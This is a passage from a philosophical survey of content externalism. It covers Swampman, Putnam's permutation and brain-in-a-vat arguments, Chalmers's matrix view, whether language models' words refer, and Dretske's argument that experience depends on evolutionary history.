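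These are serious objections to Fodor's way of separating correct uses from mistakes. They don't show that content needs a history, since another theory might draw the distinction better while still using only present facts.

### Functions without a past

Some teleosemanticists accept that content depends on functions but deny that functions depend on past selection. In *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, Hundertmark (2023) examines the two such theories he considers the most developed.

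Timothy Schroeder thinks that regulation gives things functions. The human body, for example, regulates its temperature by detecting when it is wrong and correcting it. On his theory, a state of a toad's brain represents prey if some system in the toad regulates that state to keep it correlated with the presence of prey. The system must therefore tend to change the state when there is no prey.

Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness, roughly the success of the organism and its relatives in leaving offspring. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping would contribute to fitness. Nanay applies this account to the states that immediately guide action. Someone reaching for a cup must represent its location, size and weight. On his theory, a state represents these properties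 if carrying information about them would contribute to fitness.

Swampman seems to have mental content on both theories. His body regulates itself, and it would help him to know where the cup is. But "relatives" is partly a historical notion, and Swampman has none, so only his own offspring could count as relatives.

Hundertmark's dilemma is about what these theories hold fixed in determining what a brain would do. If they hold fixed the actual body and surroundings, mental states lose their content too easily. On Schroeder's theory, the visual states of a man in a pitch-black room would represent nothing, because he has no working process to correct them. But people can hallucinate or picture things in the dark. Nanay's theory has a similar problem with an animal that lives alone on an island and has no chance of breeding. Nothing it could do would contribute to its fitness, so none of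 its states would guide action in Nanay's sense, and its movements wouldn't be actions.

The alternative is to ask what the brain would do under standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in plastic film is still soluble, because it would dissolve if the film weren't there. Likewise, the man's visual system would correct his visual states if the lights were on. But this approach has to specify the standard conditions, which for a visual system include healthy eyes, intact nerves, working muscles and enough light. Hundertmark argues that in all these conditions everything is working as designed, and that biological design plausibly comes from natural selection. If so, content depends on history after all, and the theory again implies that Swampman has no thoughts.

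The first half of the dilemma is convincing, but the second is less so, because Hundertmark argues only that design is the most plausible source of the standard conditions. One could instead say conditions are standard if they are common among creatures with brains of the same type. Hundertmark allows that a theory about types may technically avoid history, but asks what determines a brain's type. Swampman has Davidson's anatomy but not his ancestry, so he can have contents if anatomy determines the type, but not if ancestry does. Nanay rejected historical theories of function because he thought traits couldn't be sorted into types without circularity, so he can't easily give either answer.

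### Content as the best interpretation

Davidson and others start from how we make sense of people rather than from the causes of single symbols. As Putnam describes the method, an interpreter provisionally assigns references to a speaker's words, checks whether what the speaker says then makes sense, and adjusts the assignments until they make the most sense of everything the speaker says and does. On the simplest theory of this kind, what someone means is whatever the best interpretation would assign.

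Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig pointed out that this approach is in tension with Davidson's verdict on Swampman, because Swampman is as easy to interpret as Davidson. Goldberg (2012), in *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning*, thinks the tension goes deeper than they saw. He traces it to two incompatible accounts of meaning in Davidson's work, both of which tie what words mean to how people respond to them.

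In *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, Henry Jackman tries to keep both Putnam's verdict about the twins and the common view that Swampman thinks. He says interpreters consider both how a speaker has applied a word and how she is disposed to apply it. When these conflict, past use usually counts for more, partly because she can change her dispositions but not what she has already said. An Earth speaker has applied "water" only to H₂O and believes that it names a single natural kind, so the interpreter sets aside her disposition to also apply it to XYZ.

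Past use alone doesn't always settle what a word means. Suppose all magenta things on Earth have one surface texture and all magenta things on Twin Earth have another. A visitor from Earth who calls a magenta thing there "magenta" isn't mistaken, even though her past uses all involved the first texture. Her disposition to apply the word according to color settles what she means.

Swampman has only dispositions, and Jackman sees no reason why they shouldn't be enough to fix what he means when he has no past use to overrule them. Interpreters also rely on what people say later to work out what they mean now, and Swampman will soon be calling water "water". Jackman thinks even a duplicate of Davidson who appeared on an uninhabited planet 20,000 years ago could think about toasters and houses, which we classify by their function, but not about Memphis.

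This seems the most promising way to let Swampman think. It also separates the claim that the past can affect what a person thinks, which historical externalists hold, from the claim that a being without a past cannot think. Davidson treated these as one claim, but the first can be true even if the second is false. Similarly, a will determines who inherits a house, but someone still inherits it if there is no will.

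Jackman's answer depends on Davidson's assumption that meaning is whatever a good interpreter would find. Someone who thinks interpreters merely discover meanings will say that whether the past is essential to meaning doesn't depend on how much weight interpreters give it. Dispositions and good sense also may not favor just one interpretation.

### Putnam's permutation argument

The most extreme alternative to historical theories is that a person's thoughts get their content from internal structure alone, that is, from how the thoughts are related to one another, such as which lead to which. Putnam argued in 1981 that structure cannot determine what words refer to, even if we also know which sentences are true.

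Take a world that contains only two cats, Tibbles and Felix, and a rug. Tibbles is lying on the rug and Felix isn't. Now replace each object with another, using a permutation π that takes Tibbles to Felix, Felix to the rug, and the rug to Tibbles. Apply π to the reference of every word:

| Expression | Ordinary reference | New reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Tibbles" | Tibbles | Felix |
| "Felix" | Felix | The rug |
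| "The rug" | The rug | Tibbles |
| "is a cat" | Tibbles and Felix | Felix and the rug |
| "is lying on" | The pair (Tibbles, the rug) | The pair (Felix, Tibbles) |

"Tibbles" now refers to Felix, "Felix" to the rug, and "the rug" to Tibbles. "Tibbles is a cat" was true because "is a cat" applied to Tibbles. It is still true because "is a cat" now applies to Felix and the rug. "Tibbles is lying on the rug" is still true because "is lying on" now applies to the pair (Felix, Tibbles). "Felix is lying on the rug" was false and still is, because "is lying on" does not now apply to the pair (the rug, Tibbles).

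The same goes for every other sentence. For any name *a* and predicate *F*, let *r(a)* be what *a* ordinarily refers to and *E(F)* the set of things *F* ordinarily applies to. Since π never takes two objects to the same one, *r(a)* is in *E(F)* if and only if π(*r(a)*) is in π(*E(F)*), the set we get by applying π to each member of *E(F)*. So simple sentences keep their truth values, and relations work the same way with pairs. "Not", "and" and "or" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they apply to. "Every" and "some" aren't affected either, because the world still contains the same three things.

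Putnam showed that one can change what a speaker's words refer to in every possible world while keeping each sentence true in exactly the same worlds as before. Inferences also stay valid, so nothing in the structure of the speaker's thoughts favors the ordinary references. An interpreter who tried only to make the speaker's sentences true would therefore have no reason to think that "cat" refers to cats.

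Few people can believe that "cat" might just as well refer to a cat and a rug. A natural response is that cats, not rugs, cause people to say "cat". Putnam replied that this constraint, like any similar one, only adds more theory, which needs an interpretation like the rest. Suppose we add the sentence "Words refer to what causes people to use them." We can also reinterpret "refer" and "causes" by applying π, and the sentence will be true on the new interpretation.

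David Lewis answered in 1984 that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things which have them really resemble one another. The two cats are alike in a way that Felix and the rug are not. When several interpretations fit what a speaker says equally well, Lewis held, the correct one assigns the more natural properties to her predicates. This would also help with a problem Cohen raises for Fodor. Wherever there is an aardvark there is also an undetached part of an aardvark, so no counterfactual can show that AARDVARK refers to the animal and not to such a part. On Lewis's view, it would refer to the animal if aardvarks form a more natural class than their undetached parts do.

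Lewis proposed that the properties our words refer to must be natural, not merely that the sentence "Words refer to natural properties" must come out true. Putnam's reply about added theory, that we can reinterpret the word "natural", therefore doesn't defeat his proposal. A key that fits a lock would still open it if we changed the meaning of "fits". Lewis was right about this, and the same point answers Putnam's objection to the causal theory. Putnam can still ask why reference should follow naturalness. Lewis's main answer was that without some such constraint, hardly anything would have a definite reference.

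Lewis's constraint doesn't require a past, so it can apply to Swampman. But it helps less with names than with predicates. Suppose Felix joins Tibbles on the rug, and everything the speaker believes about either cat is also true of the other. If we swap the references of the two names and change nothing else, every sentence in this small language keeps its truth value and every predicate keeps its ordinary, natural extension. So naturalness can't determine which cat is Tibbles. Kripke would say Tibbles is the cat somebody gave that name. A theorist who wants to avoid history could appeal instead to which cat would prompt the speaker to use the name now, but if the cats look alike to her, either would.

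## Speakers cut off from what they talk about

If a name refers to whichever cat would prompt the speaker to use it, the speaker must be able to notice cats. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), which also contains his permutation argument, Putnam asked what happens to reference when a speaker has no such connection to the world.

Putnam began with an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. He thought that the ant hadn't drawn Churchill, since it had never seen him and didn't intend to depict anything. If the track had spelled out Churchill's name, it wouldn't have referred to him either. Putnam thought the same was true of mental pictures. He imagined people on a planet without trees who find a sheet of paper on which spilled paint has, by chance, produced a perfect likeness of a tree. They may then have a mental image exactly like the one we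 have when we picture a tree, but theirs isn't an image of a tree.

Putnam's next example was a machine that converses well enough to pass a version of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and has to decide whether the partner is a person. The machine has no eyes, ears or limbs. People who talk about apples can usually recognize them, and if they say they are going to buy some, they can do it. The machine can't do either, so Putnam denied that its word "apple" refers to apples.

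Putnam granted that the machine has an indirect causal link with apples, because its designers have seen some. He thought this link was too weak, since the machine would talk about apples in the same way if they had all ceased to exist. That can't be the whole reason, because a sailor whose village burned down last night will go on talking about it in the same way, and he still means his village. Putnam could answer that the sailor would notice when he got home. But people also refer to ancient Carthage, which none of them has seen, and they can do so only because of what others have said and written.

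### The brain in a vat

Putnam's best-known case is a brain that floats in a vat of nutrients while a computer stimulates its nerve endings, giving it experiences just like those of someone with a body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism*, every thinking creature in his version has always been such a brain. Putnam added that the machinery came about by chance. If a programmer who had seen trees had designed it, the brains' word "tree" might have been linked to trees through her, as the conversing machine's "apple" is linked to apples.

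His argument relies on what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls a causal constraint, which is the first premise here:

1. A word refers to a thing only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them.
2. A lifelong vat brain's words "brain" and "vat" have no appropriate causal connection with brains and vats.
3. So when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its words don't refer to brains and vats.
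4. So it can't truly think that it is a brain in a vat.

The vat keeps the brain alive and so helps to cause everything it thinks, but this doesn't refute the second premise. The vat contributes to the brain's use of "vat" in the same way as to its use of "tree" or "Tuesday", so this connection can't explain why one of these words in particular should refer to vats.

Putnam suggested that the vat brain's words might refer instead to parts of the world as the brain experiences it, to the electrical impulses that cause those experiences, or to the features of the computer program that cause the impulses. He thought "I am a brain in a vat" would be false in every case. The computer never gives the brain the experience of being in a vat, and, as Brueckner pointed out, a brain is not a feature of a program.

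So far the conclusion is about somebody else. Putnam also wanted to show that *we* are not vat brains. Kraft (2020), in *Brains in a Vat and Memory*, gives this further argument roughly as follows:

1. In my language, "hand" refers to hands.
2. In the language of a lifelong vat brain, "hand" does not refer to hands.
3. So I am not a lifelong vat brain.

The first premise seems trivial, but Brueckner objected in 1986 that I can't rely on it until I know which language I am speaking. David Christensen replied that I don't need to know this, because "hand" refers to what I call hands in whatever language I speak. This defends the first premise well but raises a problem for the second. If I might be a vat brain, the vat brain's language might be mine, and I have just said that in my language "hand" refers to hands. Bob Hale criticized a similar argument on the grounds that anyone who asserts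 a premise like the second already assumes that they aren't a vat brain.

Putnam said that his argument was neither purely empirical nor purely a priori. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism*, the argument might start from what we already believe about brains, computers and the use of words, and conclude that we can't coherently suppose ourselves to be lifelong brains in vats. Someone who shares those beliefs can accept this, but a skeptic who doubts all of them won't be persuaded. Thomas Nagel added that the skeptic could stop worrying that she is a brain in a vat and worry instead that perhaps she lacks the concepts she would need to think the truth about what she is.

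Externalists need only claim that an ordinary woman and a lifelong brain in a vat could be in the same brain state while the woman is thinking about trees and the brain isn't. If Putnam's causal constraint is correct, this follows whether or not we can prove that we aren't brains in vats ourselves.

### A brain that someone moved last night

Suppose that surgeons removed Clara's brain while she slept last night and connected it to a computer. This morning she seems to be gambling in Las Vegas. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) describes a similar case and holds that the belief "I am in a casino" is false. Clara's thoughts get their content from the world where she has spent most of her life, so she is thinking about real casinos, but she is in a laboratory. For the same reason, if she wonders whether she is a brain in a vat, she is thinking about real brains and vats, and if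 she decides that she is one, she is right.

A lifelong vat brain could be in exactly the same state as Clara, in matching present surroundings, and get the same signals from the same kind of computer. Yet Clara can think truly that she is a brain in a vat, and the lifelong vat brain can't. If both judgments are correct, the difference comes from the past. The original Twin Earth story couldn't show this. Clara still belongs to a community of speakers outside the vat, which might seem to explain the difference instead, but only her past makes her a member of it.

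The comparison is awkward for theories like Fodor's, on which content depends on what *would* cause a symbol to occur. The two brains have the same dispositions in the same surroundings, so Fodor has to say they are thinking the same thing. He might accept this, since he thought Swampman could think about water straight away. Most externalists would reject it, though they would probably add that Clara's words will come to refer to something else if she stays in the vat for decades, as Oscar's did after he moved to Twin Earth.

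Philosophers have often used cases like Clara's to revive skepticism, because Putnam's argument can't rule out that someone moved us into a vat last night. Kraft and Thorpe, in *Closure Scepticism and The Vat Argument*, both think such cases are inadequate for this. Kraft points out that Clara has plenty of evidence that she isn't in a vat. She knows that doctors couldn't keep a brain alive in a vat for long, and that kidnappers would have had to get past the neighbors and the dog.

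Kraft therefore offers the skeptic a stranger case, in which an alien species puts one of its members in a vat and alters all its memories of facts but leaves its concepts alone. The victim seems to remember that brains are gray and have two halves, when the brains on its planet may be blue and have eight parts. It can still think about brains, because its old causal links to them are intact, but it no longer has any evidence that it isn't in a vat. If Kraft is right, a concept can depend on what happened to a thinker even when she remembers none of it correctly.

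### Whether the vat brain is mostly right

A lifelong vat brain believes that it has hands, and most people would say that it is wrong. Chalmers argues that it is right. He calls a computer simulation of a world a *matrix*, after the film *The Matrix*, whose hero Neo lives in one without knowing it. His argument concerns people who have always been connected to a matrix that simulates a whole world in full detail:

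1. Physical particles might turn out to consist of computational processes. There would still be hands, just as there are still hands now that we know they consist of atoms.
2. Somebody outside our space and time might have created the physical world. There would still be hands.
3. Our minds might be outside physical space and interact with it, roughly as Descartes thought. There would still be hands.
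4. Having always lived in a matrix amounts to all three of these being true together.
5. So people who have always lived in a matrix have hands, and are right to think so.

On this view, Neo's word "hair" refers to something computational, virtual hair. His body in the vat is bald, but he has virtual hair, so his belief that he has hair is true. Other words keep the meaning they have for us. Chalmers thinks Neo performs actions and has friends in the ordinary sense, as long as the people he meets are conscious.

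The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because a simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet. Chalmers agrees that a simulation nobody is connected to is just a simulation. But he argues that if some computation could underlie real particles, any computation could do so if it had enough detail and were connected to people's experiences in the right way. It wouldn't matter what carried out the computation or whether someone built it as a simulation.

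Putnam had also suggested that a vat brain might have true beliefs about processes in the computer, because those processes cause its thoughts. Chalmers finds this reasoning inconclusive. Something caused chemists to talk about phlogiston, but their word still referred to nothing. So one could accept the causal constraint and say that the vat brain's word "hand" also refers to nothing. Whether that is right depends on whether being a hand requires more than a certain structure of causes and effects. Chalmers's later paper, *Structuralism as a response to skepticism*, relies on structure to answer the skeptic. But distance, for instance, obeys geometrical laws that seem to hold necessarily, and it isn't obvious that every relation with the same causal role would have to obey them. Hanley (2016) argues on other grounds, from the meaning of words for kinds, that Chalmers's view does not defeat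 skepticism.

Chalmers also rejects part of Putnam's conclusion. He accepts that a lifelong vat brain may be unable to think about brains, since "brain" is a word for a natural kind, like "water". But he thinks the meanings of words such as "computer" and "system" don't depend on the speaker's surroundings in this way. So a vat brain could correctly think that it is a system that gets its inputs from a computer simulation, even if it can't think that it is a brain in a vat.

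He adds a person who came into existence yesterday, complete with apparent memories, in a simulation that also began yesterday. His account implies the following about three people who all think that they are in a casino and that they were born in Sydney:

| Thinker | "I am in a casino" | "I was born in Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Has always lived in a matrix and is visiting a virtual casino | True | True, if the birth was in virtual Sydney |
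| Grew up outside, and entered a matrix yesterday | False | True |
| Came into existence yesterday, in a new matrix | True | False |

The newcomer in the last row is a kind of Swampman. Chalmers thinks that if a person has a past, it helps to fix the content of her thoughts, and that otherwise her thoughts are about what she is connected to now. Jackman reached a similar view by considering how we interpret speakers. Davidson would have said that the newcomer has no thoughts yet. Comparing Clara with the lifelong vat brain can't settle this disagreement, because both have a past.

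### Whether a language model's words refer

Philosophers have recently asked Putnam's question about actual machines. A language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text which words are likely to come next, and can then produce text of its own. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) adapt the story of the ant. They imagine ants whose tracks happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. Gödel proved this, not Peano, so Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants haven't said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model that produces the sentence is more like Luke or more like the ants.

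A model trained only on text can be compared to the ants because it has encountered only words, and the arrangement of words doesn't determine what they refer to. Putnam's permutation argument supports the second point. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that point, but reply that the words in the model's training text also have a history. Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read that one false sentence. He knows nothing that would distinguish Peano from Gödel, but he can still refer to Peano because he has joined a community whose use of the name goes back to the man. A language model could pick up the name from the same sentence, so its lack of experience doesn't prevent its words from referring, as long as it also belongs to the community.

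Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to prove that a language model belongs to the linguistic community, but they think the ordinary way models converse counts in favor of it. They consider two reasons for doubt. The first is that members of the community may need to be able to draw the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree. A language model should be able to do this, since it learns the connections between words. The second is that each new user of a name in Kripke's chain must intend to use it as the previous user did, and a model may not intend anything.

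Requiring an explicit intention would be too strict, because small children use names successfully without ever thinking about reference. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that an implicit intention to go along with other speakers might be enough. Luke has this intention and the ants don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models do. They report that Gary Ostertag argues that models lack it. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner also asked in 2024 whether a model without suitable intentions or functions can refer to things just through the causal link it inherits from text.

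Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, a man who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brain waves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that he can refer to Peano after reading about him. The example is a good answer to the view that speakers must have seen or touched something to refer. It is less helpful on intentions, because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and we already assume that he means to communicate.

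A model's words could also refer in an undemanding sense. If someone photocopies Luke's message, the name on the copy still refers to Peano, though nobody thinks the photocopier was talking about him. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself does, and they discuss only the words. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have defended the idea that even new sentences from a model can inherit their meaning from human text, much as a copy does. But they point out that a model can also make up a name for something nobody has named before. Inheritance can't explain what that name refers to, because no earlier user could have supplied its reference. If the model has intentions of its own, they would explain it.

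Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, had already applied Kripke's theory to a different kind of program. Their imaginary SmartCredit takes data about loan applicants and gives each a number between 1 and 1,000. It gives Lucie 550, and her bank turns her down. She wants to know what makes the number a measure of her creditworthiness and not of something else. She can't find out from the calculations, because with different training data the same program could have learned to judge people's politics instead. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and adjusted it until its scores came close to theirs. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that this history gives the number its content.

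Cappelen and Dever think that Kripke's theory needs changes before it can apply to such programs, because philosophers developed it for human beings. They want a more abstract account of how a term gets attached to something, of which Kripke's baptisms would be one case. Mandelkern and Linzen think that the standard theory may be good enough for language models as it is. An internalist can reply to the SmartCredit example, as she did to the speedometer, that 550 measures creditworthiness only because the bank uses it to do so.

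### Functions that come from training

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that a model's states would have content of their own, not just content given by users, if training gave those states functions. Training makes many small changes to a network and keeps those that improve its results. A state inside the network may therefore exist because of what earlier versions of that state did. Selected functions arise in the same way in animals, and Dretske thought that learning gives states their content in this way too.

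A language model's first round of training rewards it only for predicting text, so its states might have the function of carrying information about which word comes next, not about apples. Mollo and Millière therefore emphasize a later round, in which people rate the model's answers and training favors the answers they prefer. People tend to prefer true answers, so training can preserve a state because it carries information about apples. Mollo and Millière argue that models trained this way can meet the conditions for reference without a body or senses.

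This avoids the need for intentions, but it brings back the problem of the frog and the fly. Raters reward answers that *seem* true to them, and these are usually but not always true. So we could say that the function of the model's states is to track apples, or to track what raters believe about apples. Training on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as whether a program runs, removes the raters but covers only a few subjects. Neander and Millikan would both look for the property that explains why training reinforced those states, which may differ from case to case.

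The two approaches also disagree about a network whose randomly generated weights happen to match a trained network's exactly. It would never have been trained, so on Mollo and Millière's account its states would have no functions and no content. But if Mandelkern and Linzen are right and the network counts as a member of the community, it could start referring to Peano as soon as a user typed his name, just as Luke did when he read about him.

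Two works from 2025 consider whether such systems have beliefs and intentions of their own. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers proposes that researchers use a system's internal workings to find out what it believes and wants, and ideally keep a running log of these attitudes. One existing method is to train a small program to detect from a model's internal states whether the model is processing a true or a false sentence. If the program succeeds, those states carry information about truth in Dretske's sense, or something close to it. As the disjunction problem shows, carrying that information isn't enough to determine the states' content. An externalist will add that even a complete record of the system's internal workings couldn't determine it.

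In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever start from the behavior of language models. They argue that models answer questions and make suggestions, that we should take these descriptions literally, and that whatever answers questions has knowledge, beliefs and intentions. If so, models have the intentions that Kripke's chain requires. Putnam would have objected to the first step, because calling a machine's replies "answers" already assumes that its words mean something. His machine was also good at conversation, and he described what it did as a mere game with symbols.

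The leading models no longer fit Putnam's description of a machine without senses, or the premise, which Mandelkern and Linzen granted for the sake of argument, that a model takes in only text. Current models generally accept images as well, and many accept sound. Developers also connect them to tools for searching the web and operating other software. If all apples disappeared, a model that can take in a photograph of a fruit bowl or this morning's news about the apple harvest would not go on talking about apples in quite the same way.

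This weakens Putnam's original reason for saying that the machine doesn't refer, but some causal link was never the hardest requirement to meet, since even his imaginary machine had one through its designers. Mollo and Millière argue that adding images is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Their theory supports this, because a model could learn to match pictures with captions without any of its states acquiring the function of carrying information about what the pictures show. Someone who thinks reference requires intentions will likewise say that a camera doesn't supply them.

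## Dretske's argument that experience depends on history

Someone can accept that Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ think about different liquids and still be sure that a cold drink must feel the same to any two people with identical bodies and brains. Dretske denied this. In the last chapter of *Naturalizing the Mind*, and again in *Phenomenal externalism* (1996), he argued that intrinsic duplicates could differ in how things look, taste and feel to them. His main argument adds a claim about experience to the theory of functions that he also used for belief:

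1. What an experience is like consists in the properties it represents things as having.
2. What a sensory state represents depends on what it has the function of indicating.
3. Sensory states get these functions from the evolution of the species.
4. Intrinsic duplicates can have different evolutionary histories, and one of them may have none.
5. So intrinsic duplicates can differ in what their experiences are like.

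The first premise is the representational theory of experience. The second and third repeat Dretske's account of systemic functions.

### What people find when they attend to an experience

Someone asked to describe the experience of tasting a wine will describe the wine. Dretske thought that she had nothing else to attend to. Ramm (2024), in *How to Know That You're Not a Zombie*, similarly reports that when he looks at a tree and tries to examine his awareness of it, he finds himself attending to objects and their properties. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience.

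According to Dretske's theory, the qualities that make up what an experience is like, which philosophers call qualia, are properties that the experience represents things as having. When the sky looks blue to someone, the quality of her experience is just the color blue. The theory also covers hallucinations, because a state can represent a property that nothing nearby has. A man who hallucinates a ripe tomato is in a state with the same function as that of a man who sees one, so their experiences are alike, although only the second man is causally connected to a tomato.

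Dretske imagined a parasite that attaches itself to a host only if the host's surface is at about 18°C. He held that the quality of the parasite's experience is the property of being at 18°C, so anyone who knows what that temperature is knows what the experience is like. On this view, we should examine the host rather than the parasite to find this out. He said much the same about dogfish, which can sense electric fields.

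McIntyre objects that a person can know how various temperatures feel without knowing any physics, and that physics doesn't tell anyone how temperatures feel. He also points out that Dretske admitted that knowing what temperature is won't tell us what it is like to feel it. The same water can also feel cool to one hand and warm to the other. If both experiences represent the water's temperature, they represent the same property but feel different.

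Dretske could answer that at least one hand misrepresents the temperature, or that the hands represent something else, such as whether the water is drawing heat from the skin. Either answer would save the first premise. But he would need to find a difference in represented properties for every difference in feeling, and transparency alone doesn't guarantee that there is one, because something may affect what an experience is like without our being able to attend to it. In *Transparent Experience and the Availability of Qualia*, Loar argues against the view that careful attention reveals only how an experience represents external things.

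### Why representing might require a link to the world

Even if the first premise is true, it doesn't establish externalism. Pautz, in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, holds that experiences represent properties but that what they represent depends only on what is inside the subject. He nevertheless gives a strong argument for the opposite view:

1. When a woman sees or hallucinates a tomato, her experience matches the world only if something round is in front of her. So the experience relates her to the property of being round.
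2. Internalists must say that a lone brain that formed by chance, and has always floated in a vat, would have the same experience if it matched hers.
3. That brain has no causal or functional link to round things in particular.
4. So internalists must say that the brain is related to roundness in some way that isn't physical, and that they apparently can't explain in any simpler terms.

Externalists like Dretske can say instead that the woman's brain state has the function of tracking round things. This also explains why the state presents roundness rather than some other shape, which otherwise seems arbitrary. Some internalists deny that experience involves a relation to a general property. Pautz answers that if a round tomato happened to be near the vat, the brain's experience would still be accurate about the tomato's shape, and that internalists must explain that relation too.

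This is a good reason to think that experience depends on some tracking relation, but a weaker reason to think the relation must be historical, since a brain can have a causal link to round things now. For the third premise, Dretske relied on his general account of how a state can be mistaken.

### Why the internalist view seems obvious

Dretske admitted that there is a powerful intuition that if one person has a headache and another doesn't, something inside them must be different. According to Pautz, Dretske's main reply was that this intuition conflicts with the best materialist theories of experience and has to give way to them. Dretske also compared it to the assumption that any duplicate of a gas gauge must be a gas gauge, which is false if being a gauge depends on history.

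Pautz suggests that an internalist could answer that people give up the assumption about gauges after a moment's thought, but the intuition about headaches persists. So Dretske also needed to explain why this intuition persists if it is false. Fernández's (2001) review of the book, *Naturalizing the Mind*, identifies two sources of the intuition that Dretske discussed.

Dretske's view seems to conflict with the belief that how an experience feels helps to cause what we do. If the feeling depended on what happened to our ancestors, it might seem to have no effect now. Dretske replied, as he had about belief, that history explains why an inner state came to control a movement. This reply is less satisfying when a cook drops a hot pan. Natural selection may explain why the state in her brain makes her let go, but she thinks she let go because it hurt, and Swampman, who has no ancestors, would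 let go just as fast.

The other source is self-knowledge. The cook knows how the pan feels without studying evolution, so it seems natural that the feeling depends on nothing outside her. Dretske answered that introspection is a kind of "displaced perception", in which someone learns about one thing by perceiving another. A surgeon, for example, learns about a patient's organs by watching an ultrasound screen. Similarly, a shopper learns that she is having an experience of red by seeing the red of a tomato. She also needs a background belief that when things look that way to her, she is having such an experience. On this account she never inspects the experience itself, so introspection can't show her that its quality is internal.

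### Whether awareness of an experience takes concepts

Dretske also had a more direct argument against the intuition. A child can see the red of a tomato without having the concept of red, but she can't be aware that she is having an experience of red without it. Skokowski reports that Dretske used this to apply Putnam's twin cases to experience:

1. To be aware of the quality of an experience, a person needs a concept of that quality.
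2. Which concepts a person has depends partly on things outside her.
3. So duplicates can differ in what they are aware of about their own experiences.
4. So the quality of an experience, like the meaning of a word, is not in the head.

In 1996 the journal *Philosophical Issues* published Dretske's paper with comments by Kim, Paul Horwich and John Biro (*Dretske on phenomenal externalism*). The last step of Dretske's argument most needs defending. A woman needs the concept of arthritis to be aware that she has arthritis, and if Burge is right, whether she has that concept depends on how her neighbors talk. But how they talk doesn't affect her joints. Similarly, beliefs about experience might be wide even though experience is not.

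In *Content externalism and phenomenal character*, Ellis (2007) accepts that introspective access to experience requires concepts, and argues that the standard cases for externalism suggest that some of those concepts are wide. He concludes only that if externalism threatens privileged access to the content of thoughts, it also threatens privileged access to phenomenal character. As he points out, this conclusion doesn't require phenomenal character itself to depend on anything external.

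To reach his stronger conclusion, Dretske would have to add that experiences differ in quality only if the people who have them are aware of different qualities. Part of his theory gives this some support. Skokowski explains that Dretske counted a sensory state as an experience only if learning could make its content available to belief. The early stages of vision, which detect sharp changes in brightness, don't meet this condition. But the condition requires only that a person *could* acquire the concept, and duplicates seem equally able to do that.

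Elsewhere in the book, Dretske rejected the claim he would need. He was arguing against theories on which a state is conscious only if its owner is aware of being in it. He said that children are between three and four years old when they begin to think of themselves as having experiences, but that two-year-olds are surely conscious. He also described someone who glimpses seven playing cards and then eight, and believes both times that she has seen seven. Her two experiences differ, although she isn't aware of the difference. If that is possible, we can't infer what people's experiences are like from what they are aware of about them.

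The argument shows at most that beliefs about experience are wide. It is more useful as a defense against an internalist who says that if two duplicates had different experiences, their reports would reveal it. Dretske can reply that duplicates make the same sounds whatever they experience, and that what each means by them depends on her concepts. This reply removes one reason for internalism but doesn't support externalism, so the case for his view depends on the main argument.

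### Swampman without experiences

If Dretske's main argument is sound, Swampman has no beliefs at first, and he also feels nothing. He has eyes just like Davidson's, but natural selection didn't give them the function of indicating colors or shapes, so nothing would look any way to him. If someone stepped on his foot, he would cry out but feel no pain.

The claim that Swampman has no experiences is harder to accept than the claim that he has no beliefs. Dretske can't give Papineau's first answer to the question about eating Swamppeople, which is that they might be conscious. Learning might eventually give Swampman beliefs, but it can't give him the evolutionary history that Dretske thinks experience requires. After ten years of dealing with kettles, he might believe that one was hot, but he still wouldn't feel the heat. Dretske could avoid this strange combination by saying that Swampman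 can't acquire beliefs either, because learning requires sensory representations, but then Swampman would remain mindless for life.

### How anyone knows that they are conscious

Some years later, in *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, Dretske asked how people know that they are not zombies, meaning human-like creatures that are not conscious. He said that we do know this, but that his account of introspection in *Naturalizing the Mind* had failed to explain how. He credited Andreas Kemmerling with showing him the failure.

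The problem comes from the transparency of experience. When a man opens the refrigerator and sees a bottle of beer, the bottle is just as it would be if he weren't conscious of it, so he can't learn from anything he sees that he is seeing. Closing his eyes doesn't help either. He can feel the difference between glass and sandpaper, but he can't feel the difference between feeling glass and not feeling it.

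Dretske argued that you can't learn that you are conscious even from a pain, although a pain can't exist unless somebody feels it. He compared pains to "crocks", his invented word for rocks that you see. If you were a zombie, there would be no crocks, but you can't find out that you are conscious by looking at a crock, because it looks exactly like a rock. He thought that being in pain was being aware of a condition of the body, such as an injury, and he called the condition "protopain". A zombie could have protopain too. If protopain is all that you are aware of when your tooth hurts, you can't learn from the toothache that you are aware of the protopain.

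William Lycan holds that people have an inner sense that scans their experiences, but he grants that the scanner doesn't represent the experiences as having qualities of their own. Dretske concluded that "inner sense" is just a name for whatever way we know that we aren't zombies. Some philosophers suggested to him that if zombies have no beliefs, then anyone who believes she isn't a zombie must be right. He answered that this wouldn't rule out being a zombie that has beliefs but no feelings, and that a belief isn't knowledge merely because it can't be false.

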